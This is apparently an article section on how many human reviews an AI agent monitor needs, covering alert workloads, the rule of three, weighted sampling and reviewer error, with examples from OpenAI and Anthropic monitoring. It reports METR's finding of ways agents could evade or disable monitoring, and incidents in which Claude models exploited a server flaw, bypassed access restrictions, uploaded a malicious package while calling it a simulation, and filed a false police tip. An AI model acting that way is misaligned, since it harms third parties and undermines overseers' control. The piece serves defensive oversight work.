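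The shop is also unlikely to know its base rate. It can use an upper limit instead, and the recall guarantee still holds under a mild condition, but the threshold will be lower than necessary. In the tests, overstating the base rate by at most one percentage point raised the false-positive rate by 1 to 34 points.

The method also assumes that future harm comes from the same distribution as the harm in the unchecked runs. That may be reasonable for mistakes the shop's agent keeps making, but not for attackers, who can change their methods once the shop has set its threshold. Liu and colleagues write that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against attackers.

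## How many human reviews does a running monitor need?

Once a monitor is running, people check its alerts and read some of the runs it didn't flag to find out what it misses. The time needed to check alerts is easy to predict from their number. Reading unflagged runs can take far longer, because the missed ones are scattered among tens of thousands of ordinary runs.

### A month of alerts

Suppose the shop's agent now completes 100,000 runs a month, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

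| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

At five minutes each, the alerts take 90 hours to check, a little over half of a full-time job. More than 90% of that time goes to false alerts. But with the monitor, the reviewer finds a harmful run every 67 minutes on average, compared with about every 83 hours when reading runs at random.

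The workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. If harm became half as common, the number of alerts would only fall to about 1,040. Halving the false-positive rate would cut alerts to 580, or 48 hours of work. A second automatic check might achieve this. The language model that Solomon and colleagues added to LumiMAS reduced false positives by about 60%. The same reduction would leave the shop with 480 alerts, or 40 hours of work, if the check dismissed no true alerts.

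A small shortage of reviewer time builds up to a long delay. If the shop can spare only 80 hours a month, the backlog grows by 119 alerts a month and reaches 714 after six months. A reviewer who takes the oldest alerts first then gets to each new one about three weeks after it arrives.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar backlog. The company's automated monitors check the environments in which its models train by reinforcement learning, and a person has to rule on each one they flag, which takes more work than judging a shop's run. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them during that time.

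### What 300 random reviews can show

The 20 missed runs are among 98,921 unflagged ones, or about 1 in 4,946. Suppose the shop reads 300 unflagged runs at random, which takes 25 hours. Each missed run has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is 0.997²⁰, or 94%. Even if the monitor had missed 200 runs, there would be a more than 50% chance that the sample contained none of them.

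An empty sample does provide some information, which statisticians summarise as the *rule of three*. Let *p* be the share of unflagged runs that are harmful. A randomly chosen run is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce an empty sample only 5% of the time:

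(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore:

p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 reviews and no harm found, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could be harmful. That would be 989 runs a month. Since the monitor caught 80, its recall could be as low as 7%. The table shows how this improves with more reading:

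| Random reviews, no harm found | Hours | Most missed runs, with 95% confidence | Lowest plausible recall | Chance of finding none if there are 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 989 | 7% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 99 | 45% | 54% |
| 15,000 | 1,250 | 20 | 80% | 4% |

So confirming a recall of 80% in this way would take about 14 times as long as checking the alerts. It probably wouldn't work, because a sample of 15,000 should contain about three of the missed runs, and each one found raises the upper limit. The limit is 4.7/*n* after one and about 7.8/*n* after three. If reviewers found three in 15,000 runs, the best estimate would be 20 missed runs, but the upper limit would be 51, so recall could be as low as 61%.

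A shop can combine its monthly samples. If it reads 300 unflagged runs every month, it has read 3,600 after a year. If none was harmful, the limit falls to 82 missed runs a month. If the monitor misses 20 harmful runs a month, the shop has a 52% chance of finding at least one within the year. But combining months assumes that the agent, the monitor and the customers' requests have stayed much the same. After a model update, the old reviews are much weaker evidence.

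The number of reviews depends on the rate of harmful runs the shop wants to rule out and hardly at all on its traffic. A company with 10 million unflagged runs a month also needs about 3,000 clean reviews to show that at most 0.1% are harmful, although 0.1% of its runs would be 10,000 a month.

### Reading the highest scores first

Random sampling doesn't use the monitor's scores. If the missed runs tend to score just below the threshold, the shop can find them much faster by reading more runs in that range.

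Suppose it spends 200 of its 300 reviews on the 2,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores, and the other 100 on the remaining 96,921. How well this works depends on where the missed runs are:

| Where the 20 missed runs are | Chance of finding at least one, random sample | Chance with more reviews of high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 12 among the 2,000 highest | 6% | 72% |
| Spread evenly | 6% | 6% |
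| None among the 2,000 highest | 6% | 2% |

The shop now has to weight each harmful run it finds, because the two groups had different chances of being read. It read one in 10 of the high-scoring runs and one in 969 of the others, so a harmful run counts as 10 in the first group and 969 in the second. With these weights, the estimate of all missed runs is correct on average, however the harm is distributed. It can still be far off in any single month, because finding one more harmful run in the second group raises it by 969.

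The guarantee is also weaker for the low-scoring runs. The shop read only 100 of them, so by the rule of three, up to 3% of that group, or about 2,900 runs, could be harmful. Reading none of them would be worse, because the shop would then learn nothing about the group.

The method therefore relies on the monitor's scores to find the monitor's mistakes. This is reasonable for runs that look somewhat odd, but it fails for harm that looks ordinary, such as a return filed without confirmation when the log contains only tool calls.

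In September 2026, Anthropic described a similar incident. During a cybersecurity test that was accidentally connected to the internet, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which review finished runs and read the model's reasoning, on this incident and two others. They would have caught the other two but missed this one because they accepted the claim that nothing was real. A monitor that accepts a false explanation will presumably give the run a low score, so extra reviews of runs that score near the threshold wouldn't help.

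The shop could instead choose runs by how much damage their actions could do. It might read a larger share of the runs that refunded more than $500 or changed an address on a pending order, whatever their scores. The same weights would correct the estimate. The shop would need a list of the actions that could do the most damage, but it wouldn't have to trust the monitor.

### What OpenAI's alert counts leave open

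In March 2026, OpenAI published one of the few accounts of this review workload, for the monitor that watches its own staff's coding agents. The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, that reads the whole run, including the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the agent did what the user intended. It has no learned baseline, so the figures are evidence of how much human review a monitor creates, but not of how well anomaly detection works.

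According to IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams for review. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. The shop's monitor raises one per 93 runs. OpenAI's reviewers had about 200 moderate alerts a month, so one or two full-time staff could have checked them all, even at an hour each.

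A short list of alerts can come from a very accurate monitor or from one with a high threshold. The count would be the same whether the monitor had caught 1,000 of 1,100 problems or 1,000 of 10,000. Many of the alerts also came from OpenAI's red team, whose members deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the count is a poor guide to how often the agents misbehave unprovoked. The red team's cases could be used to measure recall, but only if someone also counts those that raised no alert.

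The absence of alerts at the highest level has the same limitation. The rule of three requires a reliable review of each run in the sample, but the monitor was the only reviewer for most of the 20 million runs. The rule therefore can't be used to conclude that serious scheming occurs in fewer than one in 6 million runs.

OpenAI compared the monitor with one outside source, reports from employees. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some incidents that they hadn't. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor could still miss up to 10% of such cases. The result also covers only the kinds of behaviour that employees notice and report.

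Some runs may never reach the monitor. OpenAI had put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9%. In October, METR, a research group that evaluates risks from AI systems, published the results of a test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR estimated that the monitor was set up to cover only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures are for different traffic at different times, so both could be right.

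If 25% of the shop's runs bypassed the monitor, overall recall would fall from 80% to 60%, because 25 of the 100 harmful runs would get no score and the monitor would miss another 15 of the remaining 75. The shop could discover this only if it drew its random sample from a complete log of the agent's work. A sample of the runs that the monitor had scored and passed would contain none of the 25.

METR also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

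### A monitor that someone else runs

A shop that builds its agent on OpenAI's models may also get some monitoring from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when its actions could have serious consequences, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Like the internal monitor, this system compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the request and doesn't learn what is normal for a particular business.

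For the models it covers, the protection depends on the interface that the developer's program uses to call the model:

| Interface | Monitored? | Can the system stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI follow the conversation from call to call | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

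OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. The guide gives no recall or false-positive rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many reviews the monitor needs.

The checks also run alongside the agent's work, so a refund may already have gone through by the time the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent doesn't reverse the refund. Since there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, a false alarm can make a customer lose the whole session.

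An alert gives the reviewer little information. The developer receives no transcript, only an identifier for looking up a category of concern. The category may be missing, for example if the developer has asked OpenAI to retain no data. OpenAI also says that the alerts are not a complete audit history. The shop's reviewer would therefore have to find the run in the shop's own log and work out what went wrong, which could easily take longer than five minutes. The shop would need that log anyway to sample the runs that raised no alert.

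### Finding out late

When a monitor misses something, the damage depends partly on how long it takes people to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) discloses several actions that the company's models should not have taken. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link shorteners to bypass a web-fetching tool's limits, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

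On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

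On September 28, Anthropic found the tip in its test logs, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on October 7, which was 81 days after the submission. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

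Filling in a form was probably an ordinary action in that test, but it was harmful because of the page the form was on. A monitor that had learned only which tools the agent normally used might well have missed the problem.

The shop's monitor misses 20 harmful runs a month, so it would miss 48 in 72 days. If the shop relied on 300 random reviews a month, it would take an average of 17 months to find the first missed run, and by then the monitor would have missed about 340. If the shop reviewed more of the runs with high scores, and 12 of the 20 monthly misses were among those runs, the average wait would be about six weeks. Customer complaints would probably reach the shop sooner in either case. But customers complain only about harm they notice, and a customer whose address the agent has leaked may never find out.

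Searches of old logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them that dated from January.

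Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million runs. A first stage selected 9.2 million runs with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. People would have needed about 770,000 hours to read them at five minutes each, so a search on this scale has to use a model as the reviewer. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

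Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. The rule of three is too crude for so few incidents, so the exact calculation is needed. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than one it didn't already know about.

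In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Under a separate agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR is to investigate the four incidents with access to the runs and to Anthropic's staff.

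### When the reviewer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that reviewers always judge runs correctly. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives when the monitor had been right, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It doesn't say how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Reviewers are more likely to make this mistake because most alerts are false. In the shop, 999 of 1,079 alerts are false, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 93% of the time. The share of correct decisions is therefore a useless measure of a reviewer's work. Tiredness probably makes the problem worse, since a reviewer reads about 12 harmless runs for each harmful one and soon expects the next to be harmless. In the studies Axelsson cited, operators stopped trusting alarms when a much smaller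 share of them were false.

Now suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful runs and mistakes 2% of the harmless ones for harmful. These rates are invented, but neither seems unusually bad for someone who spends five minutes on each run. Of the 80 true alerts, the reviewer confirms 72 and dismisses 8, so the monitor and reviewer together have a recall of 72%. The reviewer also confirms about 20 false alerts, so more than a fifth of the confirmed cases are wrong.

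The same error rates distort the results much more in the sample of unflagged runs. In a random sample of 300, the reviewer would wrongly label about 6 runs harmful, while the expected number of real finds is 0.06. Scaling those six up to all the unflagged runs would give an estimate of about 2,000 missed harmful runs a month, a hundred times the true number. A second person should therefore check every run the reviewer labels harmful, which would take only half an hour here.

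That check doesn't help with harmful runs that the first reviewer passes, and these misses raise the limit that the rule of three gives. If reviewers recognise a share *s* of the harmful runs they read, finding none in *n* reviews only supports a limit of 3/(*n* × *s*). After 300 clean reviews, the limit is 1.1% instead of 1% if reviewers recognise 90% of harmful runs, and 2% if they recognise half.

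The shop can measure *s* by mixing known harmful runs into the reviewers' queue. Thirty such runs a month would add two and a half hours of work. If the reviewers caught all 30, their miss rate would be at most about 10%, again by the rule of three. The planted runs should come from several sources, and some should be as subtle as an unconfirmed return. If they are all obvious thefts, the test will overestimate how many harmful runs the reviewers catch.

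Rereading dismissed alerts is also worthwhile. With the error rates above, the reviewer dismisses about 987 alerts, of which 8, or 1 in 123, are harmful. Among the runs that the monitor never flagged, 1 in 4,946 is harmful. An hour spent rereading dismissed alerts should therefore turn up about 40 times as many missed harmful runs as an hour spent on random unflagged runs, although only the unflagged runs can show what the monitor is missing.
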